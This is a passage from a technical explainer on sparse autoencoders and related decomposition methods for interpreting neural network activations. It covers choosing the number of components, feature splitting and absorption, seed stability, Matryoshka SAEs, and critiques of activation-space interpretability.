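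|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 17.0 | 77.3 | 19.0 | 52.2 |
| JumpReLU | 79.1 | 75.0 | 69.5 | 48.8 |
| TopK | 78.2 | 75.2 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| AbsTopK | 81.3 | 75.9 | 70.2 | 51.3 |
| Difference-in-means | 80.6 | 75.8 | 70.8 | 51.0 |

AbsTopK beat the other SAEs on both measures in all four layers that Zhu and colleagues tested, and it performed about as well as difference-in-means. The clearest gain was on Gemma's MMLU score, which fell by 0.9 points instead of about 3. The differences on HarmBench are small, and without repeated training runs we can't tell how many of them are due to chance.

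The comparison also favours AbsTopK in two ways. Zhu and colleagues set the JumpReLU thresholds by hand to vary the sparsity, although learning them is a main feature of that design. A signed SAE such as AbsTopK with m latents can also represent everything that an unsigned one can with 2m latents in opposite pairs, so a fairer test would give TopK twice as many latents.

Whether signed latents are easier to interpret depends on how the concepts at the two ends of a direction are related. "Man" and "woman" form a natural contrast. But in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, unrelated features pointed in opposite directions because this let the network represent more features in its limited dimensions. A signed latent would put two such features on a single scale, while an unsigned SAE could give each its own latent.

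## How the number of components changes the answer

NMF, ICA and autoencoders require the researcher to set the number of components, k, before fitting. Nobody knows how many features a layer holds, so k is a guess. If k is too low, components blend several features or leave some out. If it is too high, a method may split one feature among several components or give a combination of features its own component.

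A wrong guess can waste a lot of labelling work because, of these methods, only PCA is nested. With the others, changing k requires a new fit in which every component may change, so the old labels no longer apply. Dey and colleagues took two minutes per component on InceptionV1. At that pace, labelling 16,384 latents by hand would take 546 hours. If the researcher then trained an SAE with twice as many latents, labelling it from scratch would take another 1,092 hours.

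### One, two and three components in the two-feature layer

The table shows what each method returns for the two-feature layer as k grows. The vector (2, 1)/√5 points in the direction of a1 + a2. The SAE results are for a weak L1 penalty.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | (2, 1)/√5 | (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5 | impossible |
| ICA | (2, 1)/√5 | a1 and a2 | impossible |
| NMF | (2, 1)/√5 | (1, 0) and (t, 0.8), with t from 0 to 0.6 | many exact solutions |
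| SAE | (2, 1)/√5 | a1 and a2 | a1, a2 and a1 + a2 |

With one component, all four methods return the same mixture, which a researcher might label "number of features present". With two components, no exact NMF solution contains a component in this direction, so the label no longer fits any NMF component. Only PCA keeps the same first component when a second is added, although that component is still a mixture.

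ICA's components change just as much. When Liu and Han halve the number of components after a failed fit, ICA produces a new set rather than half of the old one.

The SAE finds both features at k = 2 and then gets worse, because a third latent along a1 + a2 lowers the L1 cost of the activation with both features from 2 to 1.79. If s1 and s2 are the true scores of the two features, the encoder can compute

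ReLU(s1 − s2), ReLU(s2 − s1) and 1.79 · ReLU(s1 + s2 − 1).

These three scores reproduce every activation exactly. The average penalty falls only from 0.2 to 0.198, but no term in the loss penalizes the change. The latent along a1 is now inactive whenever the second feature is also present, so it misses one in ten occurrences of its own feature.

A fourth latent would not lower the loss any further, since every activation already lies along a latent. A real layer has far more combinations of features, so many more latents can lower the loss in this way.

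### Rules for choosing k

Parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965, chooses the number of principal components by comparing the data with shuffled copies. The researcher shuffles each column of the activation matrix separately, which removes the correlations between columns, and computes the eigenvalues of the result. After repeating this many times, they keep the components whose eigenvalues in the original data exceed, say, the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones. The rule assumes that a feature worth keeping produces more shared variance than chance would.

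Cross-validated reconstruction hides some entries of the activation matrix, fits k components to the rest and measures how well they predict the hidden entries. The best k is the one with the smallest error. This assumes that the right components are the ones that predict some coordinates from others.

SOCR, a statistics education project at the University of Michigan, applies several rules for choosing the number of components to a table of six medical measurements on 33 people. Parallel analysis keeps one component. Cross-validation selects two, but gives almost no reason to prefer two over one. The errors for one and two components are 0.6662 and 0.6661, with standard errors of at least 0.07. Keeping 80% of the variance takes three components.

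In the two-feature layer, parallel analysis and cross-validation both wrongly select one component, the mixture a1 + a2. Parallel analysis usually scales both columns to variance 1, which here gives eigenvalues of 1.51 and 0.49. Shuffling the columns gives two eigenvalues close to 1, so only the first component is kept. For cross-validation, suppose we hide one coordinate of an activation and fill the gap with the column's mean. Reconstructing the activation from two components returns that mean exactly, regardless of the other coordinate. The mean squared error is about 0.09 with two components and 0.07 with one.

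Both rules fail because they look for redundancy between coordinates, and there is little of it when two features share two dimensions. A layer in superposition has even more features per dimension, and neither rule can recommend more than d components. Parallel analysis also becomes a crude test on large samples. For a million activations with 2,304 entries each, the largest eigenvalue of the shuffled data is only about 1.1, so any component with slightly more than average variance passes. A rare feature with little variance fails, however important it is.

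For NMF and ICA, researchers can instead choose the number of components, k, by stability. They fit the method several times at each k, match the components between fits and choose the largest k at which most components recur. This assumes that recurrence distinguishes real components from accidental ones. Refitting from new random starting values tests only whether the algorithm converges to the same solution. To find out whether a component depends on a few unusual activations, researchers must also refit the method on a new sample of activations.

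On the two-feature layer, this rule gives the right k for ICA, which recovers a1 and a2 from any large sample. NMF is perfectly stable at k = 1 but unstable at k = 2, where t can differ from fit to fit, so the rule again selects k = 1, where the single component mixes the two features. Components can also be stable but wrong. For example, when the two features are strongly correlated, kurtosis-based ICA returns a1 + a2 and a1 − a2 every time.

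### Splitting and new latents

SAEs can have any number of latents, and larger ones generally reconstruct activations better, so reconstruction error alone can't determine how many to use. Researchers have instead compared the features that SAEs of different sizes learn from the same layer.

In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, an SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 latents had three. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. An SAE with 16,384 latents had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. It can be informative, since nobody had expected the model to distinguish kinds of base64. Latents from a small SAE could also merge in a larger one, so the relation between sizes was more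 complicated than a tree.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) of the right size finds a canonical set of components, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two of the Gemma Scope SAEs.

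The first method, called stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent contributes information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, both SAEs already represented the same information, and the stitched SAE now counts it twice. For the GPT-2 SAEs, the outcome depended largely on whether the latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with any direction in the smaller SAE.

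Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 latents of the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller SAE's squared error rose by 0.59, about twice the rise in the larger SAE. The smaller SAE was therefore missing information, rather than representing the same information more coarsely. The other latents mostly represented information that the smaller SAE already captured. Replacing their counterparts with them reduced the number of active latents on average, which the sparsity penalty encourages.

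Some latents in the larger SAE resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations of those latents. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so training for sparsity can lead a larger SAE to learn "blue square" and drop "blue" and "square".

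To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 SAE instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It decomposed the latent for Albert Einstein into latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five in 73% of 1,000 cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

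This is good evidence that latent directions share interpretable parts, but weaker evidence that the network itself builds its representation of Einstein from those parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and its size was also chosen in advance. The network could instead store Einstein as a single feature and place it near the directions for science and Germany because all three lead to similar predictions. Bricken and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why related latents point in similar directions. Ablating the parts separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

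Stitching provides stronger evidence against completeness, because it measures information that a smaller SAE fails to reconstruct. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no SAEs as large as those trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They can't rule out that a larger SAE would find a canonical set, but the combinations they found make it less likely that size alone will produce one.

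### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem related to feature splitting that makes individual latents unreliable, which splitting alone need not do. The problem arises when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S".

We can produce feature absorption in the two-feature layer by making the second feature occur only when the first is present. If the latents use the directions of a1 and a2, an activation with both features has an L1 penalty of 2. If they use the directions of a1 and a1 + a2, the penalty falls to 1.79 and the reconstruction is still exact. The wrong solution now has the lower penalty with only two latents, even though k equals the true number of features. The second latent absorbs the first feature's direction, and the first latent switches off whenever the second feature is present.

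Chanin and colleagues obtained the same result by training an SAE with four latents on artificial activations with four features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, more general feature, the latent for the general feature stopped responding when both were present. The latents for the two unrelated features were unaffected.

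They then looked for absorption in language models by asking for the first letter of a word, a task with known answers. In one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, a latent appeared to detect words starting with S. It was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear classifier trained on the activations recognised the S. A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction aligned with the classifier's only about a fifth as well as the S latent's did, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

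Ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than ablating any other latent. The effect disappeared when the team first removed the classifier's direction from the latent, so the "short" latent was supplying the information about the letter S. A researcher who read only the S latent's strongest examples would have had no reason to suspect the gap.

To measure how common this is, they took words that the classifier got right but the letter's own latents missed, and counted those where a single other latent had the dominant effect and a direction partly aligned with the classifier's. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained on Llama and Qwen models. Making the SAE narrower or allowing more active latents reduced absorption but did not eliminate it. The count is probably too low, because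 it ignores cases where several latents absorb a feature together or where the main latent is only weakly active. First letters are also unusually simple features, so the rates for concepts such as deception could be quite different.

### The same count with another seed

Even if researchers agreed on k, they might not get the same latents twice. In an early and fairly encouraging comparison, Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers from different random seeds and fitted an SAE with 4,096 latents to each. The median latent in one SAE had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other, compared with 0.46 for the transformers' neurons.

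In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs that differed only in their starting values. They trained both, with 32,768 latents each, on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired each latent with one in the other SAE to maximize the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

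By this measure, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents, so more than half depended on the seed. The overlap is still far above chance, because even the closest of 32,768 random directions in this layer would have a similarity of only about 0.15. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the shared proportion was 30%.

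Latents that appear in only one SAE are harder to describe on average, but many are still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicted where it was active. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable components that another run would find.

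When Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents, a smaller fraction recurred across SAEs. Increasing the number of active latents also reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that smaller L1 SAEs shared more than 90% of their latents. The instability therefore depends partly on the training method and does not prove that a layer has no definite features.

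A researcher can check an SAE's stability by training a second one, but comparing two existing SAEs may not work. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so agreement between two of them may partly reflect their shared starting values. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss, and note that groups of related latents may be more consistent than individual latents.

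### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give SAEs an ordering similar to that of principal components. They name the design after Russian nesting dolls. For a list of sizes m_1 < m_2 < … < m_n, the loss is

Σ_i ‖x − x̂_i‖²,

where x̂_i is the reconstruction from the first m_i latents alone. (A further term discourages dead latents.) The first m_1 latents have to describe the whole activation as well as they can, which favours general features. Later latents can add detail, but they can't take over a general feature without harming the smaller reconstructions.

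In the original two-feature layer, suppose we use sizes 2 and 3 and apply an L1 penalty of strength λ at both. If the first two latents switch off when both features are present, they return (0, 0) instead of (1.6, 0.8), a squared error of 3.2. This happens in 1% of activations, so it adds 0.032 to the average loss. Using the third latent reduces the penalty, summed over the two sizes, by only about 0.022 · λ. For any λ below about 1.4, keeping the two true features now gives a lower loss than giving their combination a latent.

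Bussmann and colleagues trained such SAEs, with 65,536 latents and nested sizes starting at 2,048, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They compared them with standard SAEs using BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes only the average number of active latents. The table shows the results with an average of 40 active latents.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
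| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer with five sizes. The Matryoshka SAEs also scored better than BatchTopK on sparse probing and much better on TPP, although Chanin's later audit gives good reason to ignore the TPP result. As the team increased the total size from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most of the Matryoshka scores improved or stayed level, while those of other designs often got worse.

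Absorption falls enough to show that much of the problem came from the training objective. But the absorption test uses only first letters, and the design assumes that general features should come first. A rare feature that belongs to no broader category still has to fit among the later latents.

Matryoshka SAEs are also less nested than PCA. Within one trained SAE, the first 2,048 latents form a usable smaller dictionary, so their labels remain valid when the researcher examines the next 4,096. Training with a different list of sizes can change all the latents, since the early ones take part in every reconstruction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the design doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or levels of sparsity. Semi-NMF's recursive grouping also produces a hierarchy, but the researcher again sets the size of each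 level in advance.

### Is k only a choice of resolution?

One view is that k resembles the scale of a map, so different values can be correct and none is the true one. Bricken and colleagues proposed an optimistic version of this view. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise, so finding the "correct number" matters less than it seems. Leask and colleagues doubt that enlarging SAEs can uncover such a set, but they too advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

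The map comparison fits some of the evidence. One latent for base64 and three latents for kinds of base64 are both reasonable descriptions. But a coarser map should show the same territory in less detail, and the SAE without a latent for "make sure" left part of it out. Absorption also leaves gaps in a general latent that a difference in resolution doesn't explain. The results on seeds are the hardest to fit, because two SAEs with the same k have the same resolution, yet most of their latents differ.

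Researchers can choose the number of components, k, to suit their purpose when they can check a component without knowing whether the list is complete. To find a direction that steers a model towards a given topic, they can try several values of k and test the candidates on new prompts. For an overview of a layer, they can start with a small dictionary and use a larger one where more detail would help. To detect a known concept, they can choose k by accuracy on labelled examples, but they should also train a classifier directly on the activations, since Chanin and colleagues found no sparse autoencoder latent that identified words' first letters as well as such a classifier.

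It doesn't help with claims about everything a network represents. Paulo and Belrose recall the hope that SAEs could list all of a model's features, which might let researchers verify that a model will never lie. That would require a missing latent to mean that the model lacks the feature, but the latent may be missing only because k was too small, other latents absorbed the feature, or the random seed led to a different set of latents. Comparisons between networks have the same weakness. If two SAEs trained on the same network share only 42% of their latents, finding a latent in one network's SAE but not in another's is weak evidence that the networks differ.

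## Tests that put several methods on the same activations

Researchers can choose a method by fitting several to the same activations and comparing their scores, but such comparisons have favored different methods. Cunningham and colleagues found SAE latents easier to describe than the components of older methods, Liu and Han found that ICA matched public SAEs on sparse probing, and Shafran and colleagues found that semi-NMF steered models better than SAEs did. The three comparisons below also disagree. In two of them, K-means clustering, which doesn't decompose activations into additive features, comes close to an SAE or beats it.

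### K-means on an image classifier

K-means sorts activations into K groups. It assigns each activation to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The transform finds the nearest centre for a new activation, and the inverse returns that centre. K-means therefore resembles an SAE with exactly one active latent, whose score is fixed at 1.

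In the two-feature layer, K-means with four centres can reproduce every activation exactly. But the centres are (0, 0), a1, a2 and a1 + a2, so, like the clusters on a UMAP map, they stand for combinations of features rather than single features.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared single neurons, PCA, ICA, NMF, K-means and a one-layer SAE on activations from a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used an early layer with 256 neurons and averaged each neuron's activation over all positions in the image, which gave one value per neuron for each photograph.

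The team wanted a score that needs no human raters. For a direction u, they took the five photographs whose activations have the largest dot products with u and computed

II(u) = average of sim(x_i, x_j) over pairs of these five photographs.

The interpretability index (II) mainly uses LPIPS to measure the similarity between images. LPIPS passes two images through another image network and compares their activations in several of its layers. A direction scores well if the five images that activate it most strongly produce similar activations in that network. The scores are negative, apparently because LPIPS measures distance, so values closer to zero are better.

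K-means had the best average score, −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best SAE. The index has arbitrary units, so these scores are hard to interpret on their own. If zero means identical images, the images that most strongly activated an SAE latent were on average about 18% further apart than those for a K-means centre. Klindt and colleagues plotted the scores for neurons, PCA, ICA and NMF without listing averages, and K-means scored better than all of them. Using 256 or 512 centres instead of 128 made little difference.

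They checked LPIPS against an earlier experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which people saw images that activate a neuron strongly or weakly and then picked which of two new images would activate it strongly. A simple model based on LPIPS predicted people's choices for early layers with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The match was worse in later layers, so the team compared the methods only in an early layer, where the index is still a rough guide to what people find interpretable.

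Scoring with LPIPS also suits K-means particularly well, because K-means groups images with similar activations and LPIPS rates images as similar when their activations in another network are close. A component that tracked a diagonal edge perfectly could still score badly, because diagonal edges occur in photographs that otherwise look nothing alike.

The SAE had less favourable conditions. The team trained it for 200 passes over 50,000 activations, trying several sizes and penalty strengths, whereas Cunningham and colleagues used between 5 and 50 million activations. An SAE also relies on few features being present at once, and averaging over positions increases that number by combining everything in the photograph into one vector. The result is good evidence that this layer has directions that group similar images better than its neurons do, but weak evidence that K-means finds features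 better than an SAE.

### PCA, ICA, NMF and SAEs on satellite data

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, worked with two models that summarise a year of satellite imagery. For each ten-metre square of land, AlphaEarth produces a vector of 64 numbers and Tessera one of 128. These vectors are the models' outputs rather than hidden activations, but the methods apply the same way.

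The team sampled 210,000 patches of land and used about half for training and half for testing. They fitted PCA, ICA and NMF to 100,000 pixels. Each SAE had 1,024 latents and trained for 50,000 steps of about 77,000 pixels each, or 3.9 billion pixels counting repeats. Training an SAE for AlphaEarth took a median of 22 minutes on one graphics processor. The table shows the share of variance in test pixels that each method explained when using about 16 numbers per pixel.

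| Method | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| 16 original coordinates | 0.325 | 0.124 |
| PCA | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| ICA | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| NMF | 0.684 | 0.503 |
| SAE with frozen random decoder | 0.775 | 0.534 |
| SAE with ReLU and L1 penalty | 0.934 | 0.828 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.973 | 0.919 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.970 | 0.914 |

PCA and ICA explain the same amount of variance because their components span the same subspace, so we can't use variance explained to judge which method has the better axes.

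The SAEs' lead over PCA is real, but the comparison is unequal even though both methods use about 16 numbers per pixel. PCA uses the same 16 components for every pixel, while an SAE chooses about 16 of its 1,024 latents for each one. That choice can carry up to about 116 bits, as much as three or four extra 32-bit numbers. To measure the effect, Benson and colleagues kept each pixel's 16 largest scores from the full set of principal components. The variance explained rose to 0.88 for AlphaEarth and 0.72 for Tessera, closing 67% and 50% of the gap between PCA and the BatchTopK SAE.

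Another control, the frozen decoder, keeps its 1,024 random directions fixed and trains only the encoder. It beats PCA on AlphaEarth because it can select from many directions, but it leaves 22% of the variance unexplained. Learning the directions too, as the BatchTopK SAE does, reduces that to 2.7%.

The results on meaning are less favourable to the SAEs. Benson and colleagues took classes from existing maps of land cover, soil and landforms and sorted them into 20 groups, such as water and cropland. They counted a component as aligned with a class if its score alone separated the class from other pixels with an AUC of at least 0.65, in either direction. A typical original coordinate of AlphaEarth was aligned with 12 groups and a typical principal component with 9. Of the Matryoshka SAE's working latents, 80% were aligned with no group and 88% with at most one. The share aligned with at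 most one was similar, at 89%, with the frozen random decoder.

Sparsity alone can produce this result. If a latent is active on a fraction p of the pixels in a class and on no others, its AUC is 0.5 + p/2, so p must be at least 0.3 for the AUC to reach 0.65. With 16 of 1,024 latents active per pixel, the average latent is active on only 1.6% of pixels. Most latents therefore cannot align with any broad class, whatever their directions.

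The ranking reverses when the methods are compared by how many of 159 map classes had at least one component with an AUC of 0.60 or more. PCA covered 153, the original coordinates 151, ICA 149, the Matryoshka SAE 146, BatchTopK 140, NMF 139 and the frozen decoder 129. Each number comes from a single run, so the small differences may not be meaningful.

For the tests of single components, the team fitted ICA and NMF to only 30,000 pixels. For ICA, this is probably enough to avoid the meaningless directions that arise in small samples. A typical pixel can account for about 0.2% (64/30,000) of the variance along a whitened direction, compared with 77% in the earlier example of 1,000 GPT-2 Small activations. Rare kinds of land are a greater concern, because a kind that covers one pixel in 10,000 would appear about three times in the sample.

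### K-means on a small language model

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, ran an informal weekend test of how closely simple clustering could match an SAE's reconstruction of activations. He compared K-means with SAEs from the SAEBench collection on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 entries. The SAEs had about 4,000 or 16,000 latents. He gave K-means the same number of centres and fitted them to 100,000 or a million activations from web text.

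K-means explained between 72% and 87% of the variance. The older SAE designs did about as well. The better ones often exceeded 90%, but they used many active latents where K-means uses one. Applying PCA before clustering allowed a comparison at larger numbers of active latents, and this again did about as well as the older SAEs. In another researcher's test on GPT-2 with 3,072 centres, the variance explained was about 87% for K-means and 95% for an SAE with 32 active latents.

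Heimersheim had first reported that K-means explained up to 90% of the variance and that only SAEs with more than 100 active latents matched it. But he had defined variance explained differently for the two methods. After correcting this, he concluded that the result is not evidence for or against SAEs.

The activations must be far from evenly spread for one centre per activation to explain so much of their variance. If they were Gaussian and spread evenly over 512 dimensions, information theory would limit 16,384 centres to about 4%. Extreme activations at the first token of each text may be one reason for the uneven spread, because a single centre for first tokens would capture nearly all of the variance they add. Heimersheim also explained 70% to 85% of the variance in random data, in a quick trial that he had not checked. If this is right, his random data must have had a few dominant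 directions as well, and centres can explain much of the variance even in data without meaningful groups.

K-means may also work better on small models than on large ones. Many of a small model's activations depend mostly on the current token, so K-means can approximate them well with one centre per common token. In a larger model, an activation is more likely to combine several features, and K-means would need a centre for each combination.

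### Structure that the network need not use

All these scores depend on activations, and sometimes on labels or images, but not on what later layers do. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this is a basic weakness. It distinguishes features of the activations, which concisely describe the recorded vectors, from features of the model, which make its computation as simple as possible to follow. A method that analyses one layer in isolation searches for features of the activations and may miss features of the model.

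One reason is that patterns in the data also appear in the activations. Suppose the points (x, y) in a network's training data always lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats x and y as unrelated. The curve will still appear in the activations, and a researcher may find it and think it is important. Ordinary text and photographs contain far more patterns than a network trained on them can learn to use.

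An SAE may also divide activations at the wrong resolution. An SAE with 500 latents could split a curve in a layer's activations into 500 short segments, while later layers use only 100 directions, spaced finely along one part of the curve and coarsely along the rest. Every latent might be easy to describe without matching any direction the network uses.

Even the two-feature layer has this problem. Suppose the next layer takes input only from this layer's first neuron, whose value is s1 + 0.6 · s2. ICA correctly recovers a1 and a2 as the sources of the activations, but the network uses only the weighted sum s1 + 0.6 · s2, so the polysemantic neuron describes its computation better.

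### A network that squares its input

The Apollo researchers illustrate the argument with a layer of ten ReLU neurons that approximates x². A version with four neurons is small enough to work through:

n1 = ReLU(x), n2 = ReLU(−x), n3 = ReLU(x − 1), n4 = ReLU(−x − 1)

output = n1 + n2 + 2 · n3 + 2 · n4.

The output is the dot product of the activation with w = (1, 1, 2, 2), which equals x² for all five inputs in the table. We assume these inputs are equally common. The scores are the dot products of the activations with the first two principal components, before subtracting the mean.

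| x | Activation | Output | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 4 | −1.58 | 1.57 |
| −1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | −0.65 | 0.60 |
| 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 2 | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 1.58 | 1.57 |

The first component, (0.65, −0.65, 0.27, −0.27), accounts for 73% of the variance. It is exactly perpendicular to w, so moving an activation along it doesn't change the output. The second component accounts for 24% and has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with w. The rest of w lies along the fourth component, which accounts for 1.3%.

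An interpreter would probably label the first two components "x" and "size of x". Together they explain 97% of the variance, but neither is the direction that gives x². A reader of the Apollo argument who tried the ten-neuron version also found two dominant components, which came from the two sets of neurons that respond to positive and negative inputs.

The missing information is in the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, which measures how much the output would change if each neuron's value changed slightly. Here the gradient is (1, 1, 2, 2) for every input, so PCA on the gradients, without subtracting their mean, returns w as its only component. Subtracting the mean would leave only zeros, because all the gradients are the same.

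The gradient of the squared error avoids that difficulty. It equals 2 · (output − x²) · w, which varies in size but always lies along w. For x = 0.5, the network outputs 0.5 instead of 0.25, so the gradient is 0.5 · w. For x = 1, the output is correct and the gradient is zero. PCA on these gradients gives w whether or not we subtract the mean.

In this network a researcher could read w from the output weights, so the Apollo researchers describe a harder case, with 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 functions at once. Each function uses ten neurons, so the functions' ten-dimensional spaces must overlap, but later layers may read only one direction in each. Components from such a layer could look related to particular tasks and still miss nearly all of those directions. This is a thought experiment, and nobody has shown how closely it resembles a real language model.

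### Scores on networks that have learned nothing

If a score reflects what a network has learned, it should fall when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on copies with weights randomised in several ways. In many settings, the SAEs on random models scored similarly to those on trained models for both reconstruction and automated descriptions.

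A likely reason is that a random network still preserves information about its input. Each token starts as its own random vector, and later layers transform that vector without erasing the token's identity. An SAE can then give a common word its own latent, and the description "the word 'after'" will predict that latent's scores very well. The latent is easy to describe because it tracks a word in the text, even though the network has learned nothing about that word.

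SAEs on trained models may still find more than SAEs on random networks, because two sets of latents can have the same average score while one detects single words and the other detects errors in code. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks and measuring how abstract the latents are.

Klindt and colleagues repeated their comparison on an untrained ResNet50, an image network, and found that K-means directions were already easier to interpret than neurons. The image property that best predicted a direction's response was colour before training and class label afterwards. This change reflects learning, but the advantage of K-means over neurons is weak evidence of it.

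If an SAE's scores stay high on a random network, they do not depend on what the network learned, and if they stay high with a frozen random decoder, they do not depend on which directions the SAE learned. A method could pass one of these tests and fail the other, so a researcher claiming that an SAE has recovered a trained network's own features should report both.

### Testing what the network uses

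Some defenders of activation-based methods reply that components can be useful even if the network divides up the information differently. If a researcher knows that a layer represents red squares, it may not matter whether later layers use "red" and "square" separately. This argument is reasonable for detecting a concept, but it is less persuasive as a defence of any particular method, because the original neurons also contain all the information in the layer, and researchers replaced them to find a better description.

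A stronger reply is to test components causally. In the squaring network, ablating the first principal component leaves every output unchanged, which shows that the output doesn't depend on it. A researcher can rule out a component this way but can't identify w, and may still accept a component that the network never uses.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this happens when researchers patch an activation, replacing its score along some direction with the score from another input. Suppose the first coordinate of a layer's activation is 1 for one concept and −1 for another, but has no effect on later layers. The second coordinate is always 0 on ordinary inputs, but changing it would affect later layers. Patching an activation of (−1, 0) along the direction (1, 1)/√2 with the score from (1, 0) then gives (0, 1).

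The output changes because patching sets the second coordinate to 1, a value it never takes otherwise. The direction passes both tests, since it separates the two concepts and has a causal effect, but it combines a coordinate that doesn't affect the output with a normally dormant pathway. Patching each coordinate separately would expose the mistake in this example. Neither patch would change the output, because the first coordinate doesn't affect it and the second is 0 in both inputs. In a real layer, nobody knows in advance how to split a direction into such parts.

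The risk is greatest when researchers use gradient descent to search for a direction with a large causal effect, because the search favors directions that act through dormant pathways. The risk is lower for leading principal components, because PCA ranks a direction last if the activations don't vary along it.

Other methods use information about the network's computation that a single layer's activations don't contain. End-to-end SAEs are trained on how well the model performs when reconstructions replace its activations, as were some of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. Transcoders use sparse latents to predict a layer's output from its input, and crosscoders use one set of latents to reconstruct activations in several layers.

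They don't remove the problem entirely. If a layer simply rotates the plane containing the curve of x and y, it treats every point in the plane alike, but a transcoder could still divide the curve into segments and predict where each one goes. The Apollo researchers doubt that the standard version of any public method handles all their examples. Gradients measure only the effects of small changes around the recorded activations, and they depend on which output the researcher chooses. Researchers who have tried to learn sparse components from gradients report that training is brittle.

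The most direct option is to decompose the weights, which determine everything the network computes. Apollo was working on this when it published *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. The problem is much larger, because a network has many more weights than a layer has activations. A commenter on the post adds that weights alone don't reveal what a feature is about. The same weights could separate harmless categories on one set of inputs and dangerous ones on another, so researchers would still have to run the network on data to find out what its components mean.
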